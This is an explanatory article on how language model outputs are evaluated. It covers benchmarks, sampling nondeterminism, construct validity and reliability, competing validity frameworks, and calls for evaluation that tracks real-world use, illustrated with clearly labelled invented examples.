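# Validity and Disagreement in Evaluating the Output of Language Models

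## What it means to evaluate a language model's output

Evaluating a language model means giving it tasks, scoring its answers, and using the scores to judge how good the model is. A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score or by votes. Companies quote benchmark scores and leaderboard rankings when they release a new model. People disagree about what the scores measure and who is qualified to judge whether an answer is good.

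### From a request to an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns those scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the answer ends.

A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A token's probability is proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The first is chosen 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at a temperature of zero, the most likely token should in theory always be chosen, and the same request should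 always produce the same answer.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which one open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The answers differed because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number it handles at once can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the order of addition was held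 constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

At higher temperatures the variation is much larger. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) covers only two small models, but for both, almost every repeat at a temperature of 0.7 gave a new answer. Any single answer is therefore one sample from the many answers the model might have given. For this reason, *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends running each test question several times.

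Some requests are easy to evaluate. A model can word its reply to "what is seven times eight?" in many ways, but a marker only has to look for 56. An open-ended task is a request with many acceptable answers and no single correct one, such as a request for advice or an essay. Nobody can write an answer key for "help me word a letter of condolence", because the key would have to list every good letter, including those nobody has written yet. Two grieving families may also want quite different letters.

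OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are the most common uses of ChatGPT among more than a billion people, and a good part of that use involves requests with no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 26,000 real open-ended requests and had 25 people judge each answer in a sample of the replies. It argues that current methods for building models tend to assume everyone agrees on what makes an answer good, and so miss differences in what people like. It also found that different models often produced similar ideas, so an answer that is worded differently on each run may not differ in substance.

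### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has five parts, whether or not anyone writes them down: a quality someone cares about, such as reasoning or helpfulness; tasks that should bring it out; a rule for scoring each answer; a number that summarizes the scores; and a claim about the model based on that number.

GSM8K is a simple case. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* to test multi-step reasoning. The tasks are about 8,500 school mathematics word problems, each taking two to eight steps to solve. The rule marks the final number right or wrong, and the summary is the percentage right. The claim is that a model with a higher percentage reasons better. Even in this simple case, the rule can miss flawed steps that lead to the right number.

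Each part involves choices that change the result. For example, the summary number depends on how repeated attempts are scored. If a model solves a problem on one attempt out of five, its average is 20 percent, but it gets full marks if only one success is required. Both scores are valid, but the average is better for estimating what a typical user will get, while the other is better for showing what the model can do at its best.

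The design of the whole test also affects what an evaluation measures. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven design choices, including the type of task, the kind of metric, and whether a person or a machine does the scoring. It compares three evaluations of whether models could help someone build a biological weapon. RAND and OpenAI each compared people who had both a model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Google DeepMind counted how often the model produced problematic text, which doesn't measure how much extra help an attacker would get.

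*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that 81.3 percent relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer counts only if it equals the stored one. Only 13.0 percent used human ratings, and 17.1 percent used a model grader, a language model that scores the answers of other models. Most benchmarks therefore use a scoring method that suits closed questions, while a large share of what people ask for is open-ended. The review did not measure how much anyone relies on each benchmark, so the mismatch may be smaller in practice than these figures suggest. Still, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that once evaluators decide to automate scoring, they tend to drift towards measuring qualities that a machine can score easily.

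### One letter, four scores

An invented example shows how much an evaluation can depend on the scoring rule. A patient with no symptoms gets a letter with blood test results. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two or three months, is 49, and a result of 48 or more suggests diabetes. Their kidney results are normal. Because one raised result is not enough to diagnose diabetes in this patient, the letter asks them to book a repeat test within two weeks. The patient pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks what it means.

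Answer A is long and thorough. It explains the test, the figure, the threshold and the kidney results, and it mentions the repeat test in its last paragraph. Answer B is short and kind. It opens with "Book a repeat blood test in the next two weeks", then says that the result is just over the threshold for diabetes and that one test cannot confirm the diagnosis. It leaves out the exact figure, the kidney results and what HbA1c is.

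We can score both answers in four ways. The first is a checklist of six key facts. In the second, 100 users see the answers side by side and vote. In the third, a doctor fills in a rubric (a written list of criteria) that gives up to five points each for accuracy, completeness, safety and plain language. In the fourth, 100 patients receive Answer A, another 100 receive Answer B, and we count how many in each group book the test in time.

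| Scoring method (all figures invented) | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts present, out of 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Votes from 100 users | 35 | 65 | B |
| Doctor's rubric, out of 20 | 16 | 15 | A |
| Patients who book in time, out of 100 | 61 | 78 | B |

Nobody has made a mistake here. The checklist gives points for completeness, so the long answer wins. The users favor what they enjoyed reading. The doctor's verdict is close and depends on the weights. If Answer A earned 5, 5, 4 and 2 on the four criteria and Answer B earned 4, 2, 4 and 5, then A leads by 16 to 15 when the criteria count equally, but B leads by 20 to 18 when the points for plain language are doubled. Counting bookings favors an answer with an instruction that patients can't miss.

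The agreement between votes and results in this table also doesn't show that votes are a good stand-in for results. If Answer B opened with "This is nothing to worry about" instead, it might well win more votes, but fewer patients would book.

Research on real medical text has found similar splits. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, found that lay people rated model-rewritten scan reports as 87 percent more understandable than the originals. Clinicians thought the rewritten reports accurate on the whole but were more doubtful about sending them out unsupervised, and about 1 in 100 contained a clinically significant error. A patient who chooses the clearer report is unlikely to spot such an error. Asking clinicians doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, clinicians mostly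 found model-written questions about laboratory results clear but differed over their validity and usefulness. *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT* points to several studies of medical chatbots that used ratings only from professionals, not patients.

### Constructs, validity and reliability

The users and the doctor in the example both judged how "good" the answers were, but they meant different things by it. Measurement specialists use the term construct for an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that people can't observe directly and instead infer from behaviour. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out seven kinds of such evidence. Reliability is the degree to which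 repeating a measurement gives the same result.

An evaluator can give the model the same request again or ask a second doctor to score the same answer. The Iowa Measurement Research Foundation (IMRF, 2022) warns in a teaching module that evidence from one of these checks cannot replace evidence from the other. For example, two doctors may agree perfectly about an answer that the model would not give if asked again.

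A measure can be reliable and still invalid. IMRF describes a spelling test for eleven- and twelve-year-olds with 38 questions, each showing four words, one of which may be misspelled. If a school gives the test twice and gets nearly the same marks, the marks are reliable and probably a fair measure of spelling. If the school then reports them as "writing quality", the marks are still reliable but the label is wrong, because a child can spot every misspelling and still be unable to build a paragraph. This is why IMRF argues that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself.

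American colleges did something close to this on a large scale. Dobrić (2018), in *Reliability, Validity, and Writing Assessment*, recounts how the board that ran college entrance examinations replaced essays with multiple-choice tests, which were much more reliable but much less valid as tests of writing. The board had reason to worry about essays. In a 1961 study, 53 readers scored 300 pieces of writing on a nine-point scale, and 94 percent of the pieces received at least seven different scores. The readers had no guidance or shared training, so the figure overstates the problem. But the switch to multiple-choice tests also harmed teaching. By the mid-1970s, according to Dobrić, American schools hardly taught writing at all.

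Reliability still matters. *What's Valid?*, an ASCD column for teachers, states that a test must be reliable before anyone can draw a valid conclusion from it, but that reliability alone is not enough. If the score for the blood-test answer varies widely from run to run, a single score can't support any claim.

### Who uses the scores

Developers use scores to choose between versions of a model, to decide whether one is ready for release and, Wallach and colleagues add, to decide whether to redesign a system. Buyers use them to choose a product. In its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. Investors look at scores for signs of which company is ahead. Regulators have begun to include evaluations in their rules. The European Union's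 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate, among other things, external validity, meaning that the results carry over from the test to real conditions.

These readers do not need the same thing from a number. A developer with two versions of one model may need only to know which is better. A hospital that wants a chatbot to explain blood tests needs to know what its own patients will do after reading the answers, and a regulator may need to know whether a risk has passed some limit, whichever model comes first. Some of the quarrel over evaluation comes from people who have different uses in mind, but not all of it. They also part on these questions:

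- Does a benchmark need a careful definition of the quality it measures, or is it enough that it puts models in the right order?
- Who decides what counts as a good answer, and does there have to be one standard for everybody?
- When a score misleads, is the test at fault, for example through a wrong answer key, or is the concept behind it too vague for any test to capture?
- Do benchmarks with different names measure different things, or mostly one general ability?
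- Do high scores predict that a model will serve people well in real use?
- Do the votes behind some leaderboards, once statisticians have turned them into ratings, reflect the quality of open-ended answers or only their appeal?
- Can written criteria and model graders take the place of human judgement?

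## The view that evaluation is social science measurement

Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. Qualities such as reasoning and harmfulness are abstract, and people dispute what they mean. Social scientists have faced the same difficulty for more than fifty years with democracy, ideology and media bias. They have learned to write down what they mean by a concept before they build a test for it, and to check the resulting numbers in several ways. Wallach and colleagues want AI evaluators to do the same, rather than give a chatbot a competency test meant for humans and take the score at face value.

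### Where the idea comes from

*Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) recounts that before the 1940s, test builders mostly wanted to predict performance and tended to regard a test as valid for anything it predicted. This works when there is a trustworthy result to predict. For example, an employer can compare scores on a typing test with how fast people type at work. It is harder to validate an anxiety test this way, because checking it against an older test assumes that the older one is valid, and checking that one would take a third.

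In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way around this, which was to check whether a test's scores relate to other things as theory predicts. If theory links anxiety to more depression and lower self-esteem, scores on an anxiety test should rise as depression rises and fall as self-esteem rises. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of predicted relationships a nomological network. Hathcoat notes that researchers in education and the social sciences have never found relationships lawlike enough to build the network Cronbach and Meehl described, but researchers still test a measure through its relationships. Samuel Messick, another psychologist, later broadened construct validity to include any evidence about what a score means, and argued that the consequences of testing matter to validity too.

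The framework's structure comes from political science. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, separate disputes about concepts from disputes about measurement. Suppose a researcher scores Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when a single party dominated its politics. One critic objects that the researcher misjudged how fair the elections were. Another objects that a country with extreme poverty isn't fully democratic, however fair its elections. The researcher can answer the first critic by going back to the records, but not the second, who rejects the researcher's definition of democracy.

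In 2021 Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought measurement theory to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*, which the later paper cites for its list of checks on validity.

### From a concept to a number

The framework has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition that specifies which observable things count as signs of the concept. The measurement instruments are the working procedures, such as guidelines for raters, scoring rules and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). The measurements are the resulting numbers. Four processes link these levels, and Wallach and colleagues explain them using the example of text that demeans social groups.

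Systematization is the step from the background concept to a definition. The evaluators first choose which groups to cover, for instance women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They might then define demeaning text as text with dehumanizing or offensive associations, or text that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. That definition still leaves much open to interpretation, so they use research in fields such as sociolinguistics and social psychology to identify specific linguistic patterns. The paper lists five: equating a group with an animal, advocating treating it like an animal, equating it with an object, noting object-like qualities in it, and equating it with a disease or disorder. Finally, the evaluators decide to count how often each pattern occurs in an answer and add up the counts.

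Operationalization means turning the definition into working procedures. The evaluators must first choose who will do the counting. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the affected groups know what it is like to be the target, and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) cost the least but may need more training. Whoever they choose will need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a few trial runs to reveal disagreements. If the work turns out to be too expensive or too confusing, the evaluators may have to revise the definition.

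Application means using the instruments on actual answers, and which answers evaluators should use depends on their purpose. Evaluators who want to know what an ordinary user is likely to see need a sample from ordinary use, while those building a filter may learn more from answers that people got by trying to provoke the system. If nobody has used the system yet, evaluators can't just replay users' conversations with an older one, because what a user types next depends on what the system has just answered. They can simulate users with software, but then they have to check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

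The fourth process, interrogation, is checking whether the instruments and the numbers are valid. An earlier version of the paper had only the first three.

One practical reason Wallach and colleagues keep the definition separate from the procedures is that people without technical training can then question it. A wheelchair user with no training in computing can read a list of five patterns and point out what is missing, but would have a hard time finding the omission in a classifier. If nobody writes the definition down, somebody has still chosen one, but only people who can read the code and the scoring rules can argue with it. The earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of hate speech, which can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable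 groups. A policymaker can have a view on which of these a test should cover without knowing how a classifier works.

Including more people in the debate doesn't settle it, though. Hate speech is a contested concept, meaning that informed people disagree about what it is, and the framework has no rule for whose definition to use when a company and its users disagree.

### How one pattern can reverse a result

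An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the definition. Suppose raters read 1,000 answers from each of two systems and count the five patterns. One rater, who has a disability, objects that the list leaves out the familiar pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational" for holding down a job or doing their own shopping. (Wallach and colleagues mention "inspirational" as a pattern that members of the groups might find missing.) The evaluators add it as a sixth pattern and count again.

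| Pattern (all counts invented) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equates a group with an animal | 6 | 3 |
| Advocates animal-like treatment | 2 | 1 |
| Equates a group with an object | 9 | 5 |
| Notes object-like qualities | 7 | 4 |
| Equates a group with a disease or disorder | 12 | 8 |
| **Total under the first definition** | **36** | **21** |
| Calls disabled people "inspirational" | 5 | 31 |
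| **Total under the second definition** | **41** | **52** |

System A looks much worse under the first definition, and System B looks worse under the second. The raters counted correctly both times. We couldn't determine which system is worse with a larger sample or a better classifier, because the two totals are counts of different things.

The result also depends on the rule for combining the patterns. The second total counts one "inspirational" as being as bad as one comparison with an animal, and plenty of people would disagree. If each "inspirational" counts $w$ times as much as an instance of any other pattern, System A scores $36 + 5w$ and System B scores $21 + 31w$. The scores are equal when $w = 15/26$, or about 0.58. Someone who thinks "inspirational" is half as bad as the rest gets 38.5 for System A and 36.5 for System B, which makes System A worse again. This is why Wallach and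 colleagues include the rule for combining the patterns in the definition.

### Seven checks on validity

Wallach and colleagues call their seven kinds of evidence "lenses", and all seven apply to the definition as well as to the procedures.

Face validity is whether the definition, the instruments and the results look reasonable. A colleague might glance at the list of patterns and ask why it includes no slurs. A failure is a reason to investigate further, but it proves little because it rests on someone's impression.

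To assess content validity, evaluators examine the same material more closely. They check whether people contest the concept, whether the definition includes all the relevant signs and no others, and whether the scores are combined correctly. The definition here lacks content validity because it omits the "inspirational" pattern. A procedure can also fail, for example if a bug leaves the sixth pattern out of the sum and the evaluators publish totals of 36 and 21 instead of the 41 and 52 their definition requires.

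Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same or a similar concept. The evaluators could compare the raters' counts with those of a classifier trained to find the same patterns. Because both use the same definition, a large disagreement would suggest a fault in the procedures. If they compared the counts with a measure of stereotyping instead, a large disagreement could come from the definitions, the procedures or both. As with the anxiety test, the comparison only helps if somebody has already established that the other measure is valid.

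The evaluators check discriminant validity by comparing their counts of demeaning text with measures of something different, such as hostility. "Your essay is dreadful", for example, is hostile but demeans no social group. If the counts correlate almost perfectly with hostility, the raters may be marking hostile text instead of demeaning text. No correlation at all would also be suspicious, because demeaning text is often hostile.

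Hypothesis validity is whether the numbers agree with something people already know about the concept. If demeaning text is a common source of user complaints, the counts should reflect that. Predictive validity is whether evaluators can use the numbers to predict something outside the definition. Wallach and colleagues suggest predicting whether the user's request mentioned one of the chosen groups, since demeaning answers often follow such requests. This is fairly easy to predict, and a score could pass the test without showing how users will fare with the system. If either check fails, the definition or the procedures may be at fault. Repeating the check with another instrument built on the same definition helps to determine which. If the second instrument passes, the problem is probably in the first one's procedures.

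The last lens, consequential validity, concerns the effects of measuring. If a company uses the counts to suppress demeaning text, it may also block answers to disabled people who ask for help writing about their own lives. Raters may suffer from reading distressing material all day. Groups that the evaluators left off the list may get less protection than before. These are good reasons to reconsider the evaluation, but it's debatable whether they concern its validity. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that support for what a score means and support for how people use it are incompatible concerns, and that calling both "validity" has held the field back. This distinction is useful here because a harmful consequence shows that somebody should change how they use the counts, but not that the raters missed anything.

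### Benchmarks that skip the definition

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often jump from a background concept straight to an instrument. Their main examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both come with a general definition of a stereotype but don't specify what stereotyping looks like in practice, so the crowdworkers they relied on had to use their own ideas of what a stereotype is. For example, the statement that women live longer than men is a true generalization about a social group. One crowdworker might count it as a stereotype and another might not, and if both sets of judgements go into the same benchmark, it's unclear what the score measures. The complaint builds on a detailed inventory of such pitfalls that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, including Wallach, published in 2021.

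Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning do a little better. Their creators usually say something about what they count, such as correct final answers, correct steps or unnecessary steps. But they define the concept differently. MATH, a set of competition problems, describes it in terms of problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath, a much harder set, describes it in terms of what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could do well by one standard and badly by the other, and both results would be called mathematical reasoning. Wallach and colleagues also point to a 2022 finding that scores sometimes correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a system's training data. This is a failure of discriminant validity, since a system that can reason about 23 should be able to reason about a rarer number. The models tested are several years old, so the finding is better evidence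 of what can go wrong with such tests than of how today's models do arithmetic.

The third example, regurgitation, looks more technical. A system regurgitates when it repeats pieces of its training data word for word or nearly so, which matters for privacy and copyright. An evaluator could count any training text that appears in any use of the system, or only text that an attacker could extract efficiently. The evaluator also has to set a minimum length, since a passage of 40 tokens counts if the minimum is 30 but not if it is 50. Other decisions are whether a translation counts as nearly word for word and what to do if the developer won't disclose the training data. Each decision changes the regurgitation figure that a court or regulator might see.

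These examples show that the problem exists in well-known tests, but finding out how common it is requires a wider survey, such as Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks. A vaguely defined test can still be useful, since it may rank systems in much the same order as a precise one.

### Does validity belong to the test or to the reading of its scores?

Wallach and colleagues write about the validity of instruments, but add that an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another. This touches on a long dispute among test theorists.

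Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that validity is a property of the test. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this account, a mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. It was valid before anyone checked it and stays valid even if someone uses it for a foolish purpose. Denny Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues that validity therefore has no degrees or kinds. Borsboom regards what people call face validity or predictive validity as activities, such as asking people what they think of a test or seeing what it predicts, that help researchers find out whether the test is valid. He compares validity to truth, and these activities to testing a theory.

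This standard is hard for a benchmark of "reasoning" to meet. Reasoning ability would have to exist in language models and differ between them, and those differences would have to cause the differences in scores. Correlations with other tests can't establish this on their own. Borsboom and colleagues prefer to start from a theory of how people arrive at their answers. Hathcoat describes their example, in which children say which way a balance scale will tip. Psychologists have theories about the strategies that children use at different ages, so they can design questions that a child using a particular strategy should get wrong, then check whether children make the errors the theory predicts. Hathcoat adds that Borsboom has given few details of how to establish such a causal link in general.

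The test theorist Michael Kane, like IMRF with its spelling test, holds that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of the scores, and that a bolder claim needs stronger evidence. Hathcoat gives the example of 20 questions about statistical hypothesis testing. A lecturer who wants to know whether students have learned the course material can check the questions against the syllabus, but that check isn't enough if the university uses the same scores to decide who gets into a program.

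Kane's approach means writing out the steps between a score and a conclusion and finding the weakest one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts it to machine learning in four stages: state the inference, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Suppose somebody concludes from the second total in the invented example that users will meet more demeaning text in System B. This depends on the raters having counted accurately, the 1,000 answers being typical of ordinary use, and the six patterns covering what "demeaning" means to the groups concerned. If the answers came from people who were trying to provoke the system, the second condition fails, and the conclusion is unsupported even if the other two hold. The evidence would still support the narrower conclusion that System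 B produces more of these six patterns when people try to provoke it.

The joint standards of the professional bodies for testing in the United States define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests". Shepard (2016) quotes this definition in *Evaluating test validity* and defends the decision to treat interpretation and use as one idea. Borsboom, Cramer, Kievit and two co-authors object that this kind of view has absurd consequences. If validity is the strength of the evidence, an interpretation of a score can be valid for decades and stop being valid when new evidence arrives, although the test and what it measures have stayed the same.

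Freiesleben and Zezulka see the two accounts as complementary, as does Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*. On this reading, Borsboom describes what has to be true for a test to measure something, and Kane describes how to justify a conclusion from its scores. That seems right for language models, but how much each account matters depends on the concept. Wallach and colleagues allow both for concepts that cause their observable signs and for concepts that consist of them. Demeaning text is plausibly the second kind, because comparing people to animals is itself a way of demeaning them, and there is no need to look for a hidden quantity behind the comparison. Reasoning is more like the first kind, because people who say that a model reasons well usually mean that something in it produces the right answers and will keep producing them on new problems.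 It is hard to assess that claim without asking Borsboom's question about causes.

### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, build a framework for AI evaluation on the idea that a test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. They think much of the discussion, including the work of Wallach and colleagues, concentrates on whether a test measures the concept its designers had in mind. A benchmark that measures reasoning poorly may still be good evidence for a more modest claim, but someone who concentrates on the intended concept might conclude that the benchmark supports no claims at all.

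The first step in their method is to ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which they define as something directly measurable, or about a construct. Accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. The next step is to ask whether the evaluators measured what the claim is about. If they measured something else, the last step is to ask whether the result supports the claim directly or only by way of a construct. Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. We can reasonably infer that it will also do well on textbook linear algebra, and anyone can check by giving it the textbook questions. We would need much more evidence to say that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

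In a longer example, Salaudeen and colleagues ask how far the evidence in the original GPQA paper supports increasingly broad claims. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts.

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Evidence it needs | What the GPQA paper provides |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences | The questions cover the subjects, and the result holds for other question formats and settings | Questions by experts, who do much better on them than non-experts. Some topics may be missing, and there is no comparison with other science tests |
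| The model accurately answers scientific questions in general | All of the above, and scores that predict results on other measures, such as real graduate exams | A comparison with human experts, but no test of whether scores predict later performance |
| The model has a general ability to reason | All of the above, and signs that the score reflects reasoning and not knowledge or memory | A comparison with people who could use Google, but no correlation with other tests of reasoning |

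The same score can be good evidence for the claim in the top row and weak evidence for the claim in the bottom row. Companies often prefer the broader wording. Salaudeen and colleagues give an example from Anthropic, which presented GPQA results under the heading of graduate-level reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues differ from Wallach and colleagues on how much a definition matters. They accept that if olympiad scores reliably predict results on textbook algebra, people can use them for that purpose even though nobody has agreed on what mathematical reasoning is. This saves a lot of work when there is a clear outcome to predict. It helps much less with demeaning text, because checking whether a score predicts how much of it users will see requires counting it, and counting it requires a definition. For claims about constructs such as reasoning, Salaudeen and colleagues ask for more than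 Wallach and colleagues do. They want a nomological network that relates reasoning to other abilities and to observable results, and they acknowledge that AI researchers don't yet have one.

### Objections

One objection Wallach and colleagues have heard in conversation is that current tests may be flawed but "they kind of work and everyone uses them". They reply that this isn't good enough now that people use these systems in so many real situations, and that it's hard to compare the risks and limits of different systems without a standard process. The reply is convincing for a regulator or a hospital, who need to know what a score means, but less convincing for a developer comparing two versions of a model, who can accept a badly named test as long as it identifies the better version. They also rely on a growing awareness that current tests are poor, but an example of a bad definition leading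 to a bad decision would have made the point better.

Others say that they already check their instruments against labelled data, such as examples that people have marked as demeaning or not. Wallach and colleagues answer that this is one narrow kind of check, and the invented example shows that they are right. If raters had labelled the data using the first five patterns, they would have marked every "inspirational" answer as harmless. A classifier that matched their labels perfectly would then rate System A as worse, and no one could tell from the labelled data that disabled users might disagree.

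People use AI systems for subjective, human tasks, so many of the concepts involved in evaluating them concern people and society, such as helpfulness, stereotyping and harm. This is a reply to the objection that AI evaluation isn't social science. The reply is a stretch for a test of whether a computer program runs without errors, where there is little to dispute until someone calls the score "programming ability". For deciding where the social science view applies, the distinction between criteria and constructs is more useful than the one between technical and social topics.

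Wallach and colleagues say that the framework won't be a heavy burden for anyone who already thinks about their assumptions, and that nobody has to consult social scientists to use it, though doing so is probably a good idea when the stakes are high. They agree that persuading the whole field would be a lot of work, but say the same of any other way of improving matters. They also point out that computer science has gained from similar separations before, as when IBM's engineers separated the logical structure of the System/360 computer from its physical construction in the 1960s.

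These replies are only partial answers. Writing down a list of patterns costs little, but it is expensive to recruit members of several social groups, train raters and run seven kinds of check, and the paper gives no estimate of the expense. An evaluator who saves money by consulting nobody also loses one of the two main benefits that Wallach and colleagues promise, a wider range of people in the debate. The IBM comparison makes it only plausible that the separation will help. The paper reports no trial comparing teams that used the framework with teams that didn't, so we can't tell how much better the resulting evaluations would be. Wallach and colleagues themselves write that the framework is not a panacea, and that better measurement doesn't automatically lead to better policy.

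The framework's largest gap concerns how much validity is enough. Wallach and colleagues call this one of the trickiest parts of the process and say there are no definitive answers, though the standard should be higher when more is at stake. Hathcoat reports a similar complaint, that Messick's broad notion of validity left test developers unsure where to start and stop gathering evidence. Suppose the raters' counts of demeaning text have a correlation of 0.7 with the classifier's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One evaluator may find that good enough to publish while another sends the raters back for more training, and the framework provides no way to settle their disagreement.

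Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that the people involved agree beforehand on how much risk they will accept, require stringent evidence and independent replication for uses such as medical triage, and accept less when the system only solves puzzles. They also want the decision and the reasons for it recorded, so that others can challenge them. This tells people when to set the standard of evidence and who should help set it, but not how high it should be. That question already matters in law, because Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have considerably more obligations.

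## The view that evaluation must track performance in real use

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue that static benchmarks cannot show that systems already in use work well. A benchmark is static when its questions stay the same and no user takes part. Hanna Wallach and Olawale Salaudeen, who led the work on the two frameworks in the previous section, are among the paper's ten authors, so its view is hardly opposed to theirs. But it starts from a different concern, that doctors, lawyers and teachers have taken up these systems, often with little idea beforehand of how well they would work.

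Weidinger and colleagues credit benchmarks and leaderboards with pointing researchers towards shared goals, but object that people now rely on the scores for decisions far outside research. A buyer can't infer from a score on fixed questions how the system will do in another field or for another group of users. Weidinger and colleagues also think the usual alternatives, one-off audits and red teaming (in which people attack a system to find its faults), reveal problems but don't amount to a systematic assessment.

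They want a science of evaluation. In their account, a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses, and instruments that give consistent results which carry over to other settings. Researchers keep improving both. The paper offers no such theory for chatbots, but one might be that patients act on a message when its first sentence tells them what to do. That would explain why the short Answer B got more bookings in the invented blood-test example. It also predicts that a reminder about a missed vaccination would get more bookings if it opened with the instruction. If the prediction failed for patients over 75, researchers would learn from that and could revise the theory. They learn much less when models master a benchmark within months and someone publishes a harder one.

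### Drugs, cars and thermometers

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from other fields. The first is that tests improve safety when they track real risks, both before and after release. Drug developers test in stages so that few people are exposed to a drug while its dangers are still unknown, and aircraft designers begin with simulations. Some harms still appear only in use. A drug may have a rare side effect, doctors may prescribe it for a condition nobody tested it on, or it may affect a group that was barely represented in the trials. Doctors, patients and manufacturers therefore report adverse events to public databases. Reports to the American vaccine database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Health authorities issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for the group most affected, boys aged 12 to 17. Reports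 from use can also change the tests done before release, as when reports of medical devices failing along racial lines led to new guidelines on who should take part in trials.

People also have to keep revising what they measure. The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers and responded with driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, so attention moved to seatbelts and to "crashworthiness", or how well a car protects people in a crash, which is the manufacturer's responsibility. European regulators later widened the idea to include pedestrians and cyclists, so a car that protected its driver perfectly could still count as unsafe.

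Scientists revise their measuring instruments along with their concepts. Two thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between, because liquids don't expand evenly as they warm. Early scientists looked for a more reliable liquid because of such disagreements, and they learned more about what temperature is by calibrating thermometers. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that no single instrument is perfect and that evaluators should compare several.

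The paper's last lesson is that good testing needs institutions, but its history is muddled. It credits the chemist Harvey Wiley and the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, and credits that act with creating the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Wiley and Adams campaigned for an earlier law, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, and the FDA has had its present name since 1930. Congress passed the 1938 act after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. Wiley's best-known experiments, in which volunteers nicknamed the Poison Squad ate food containing common preservatives, began at the Department of Agriculture in 1902, before there was a federal law to enforce. The paper presents these experiments as something a regulator made possible, but they are a better example of testing that helped bring about regulation. They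 do support the more modest point that a government laboratory could run a multi-year study that a lone researcher could not.

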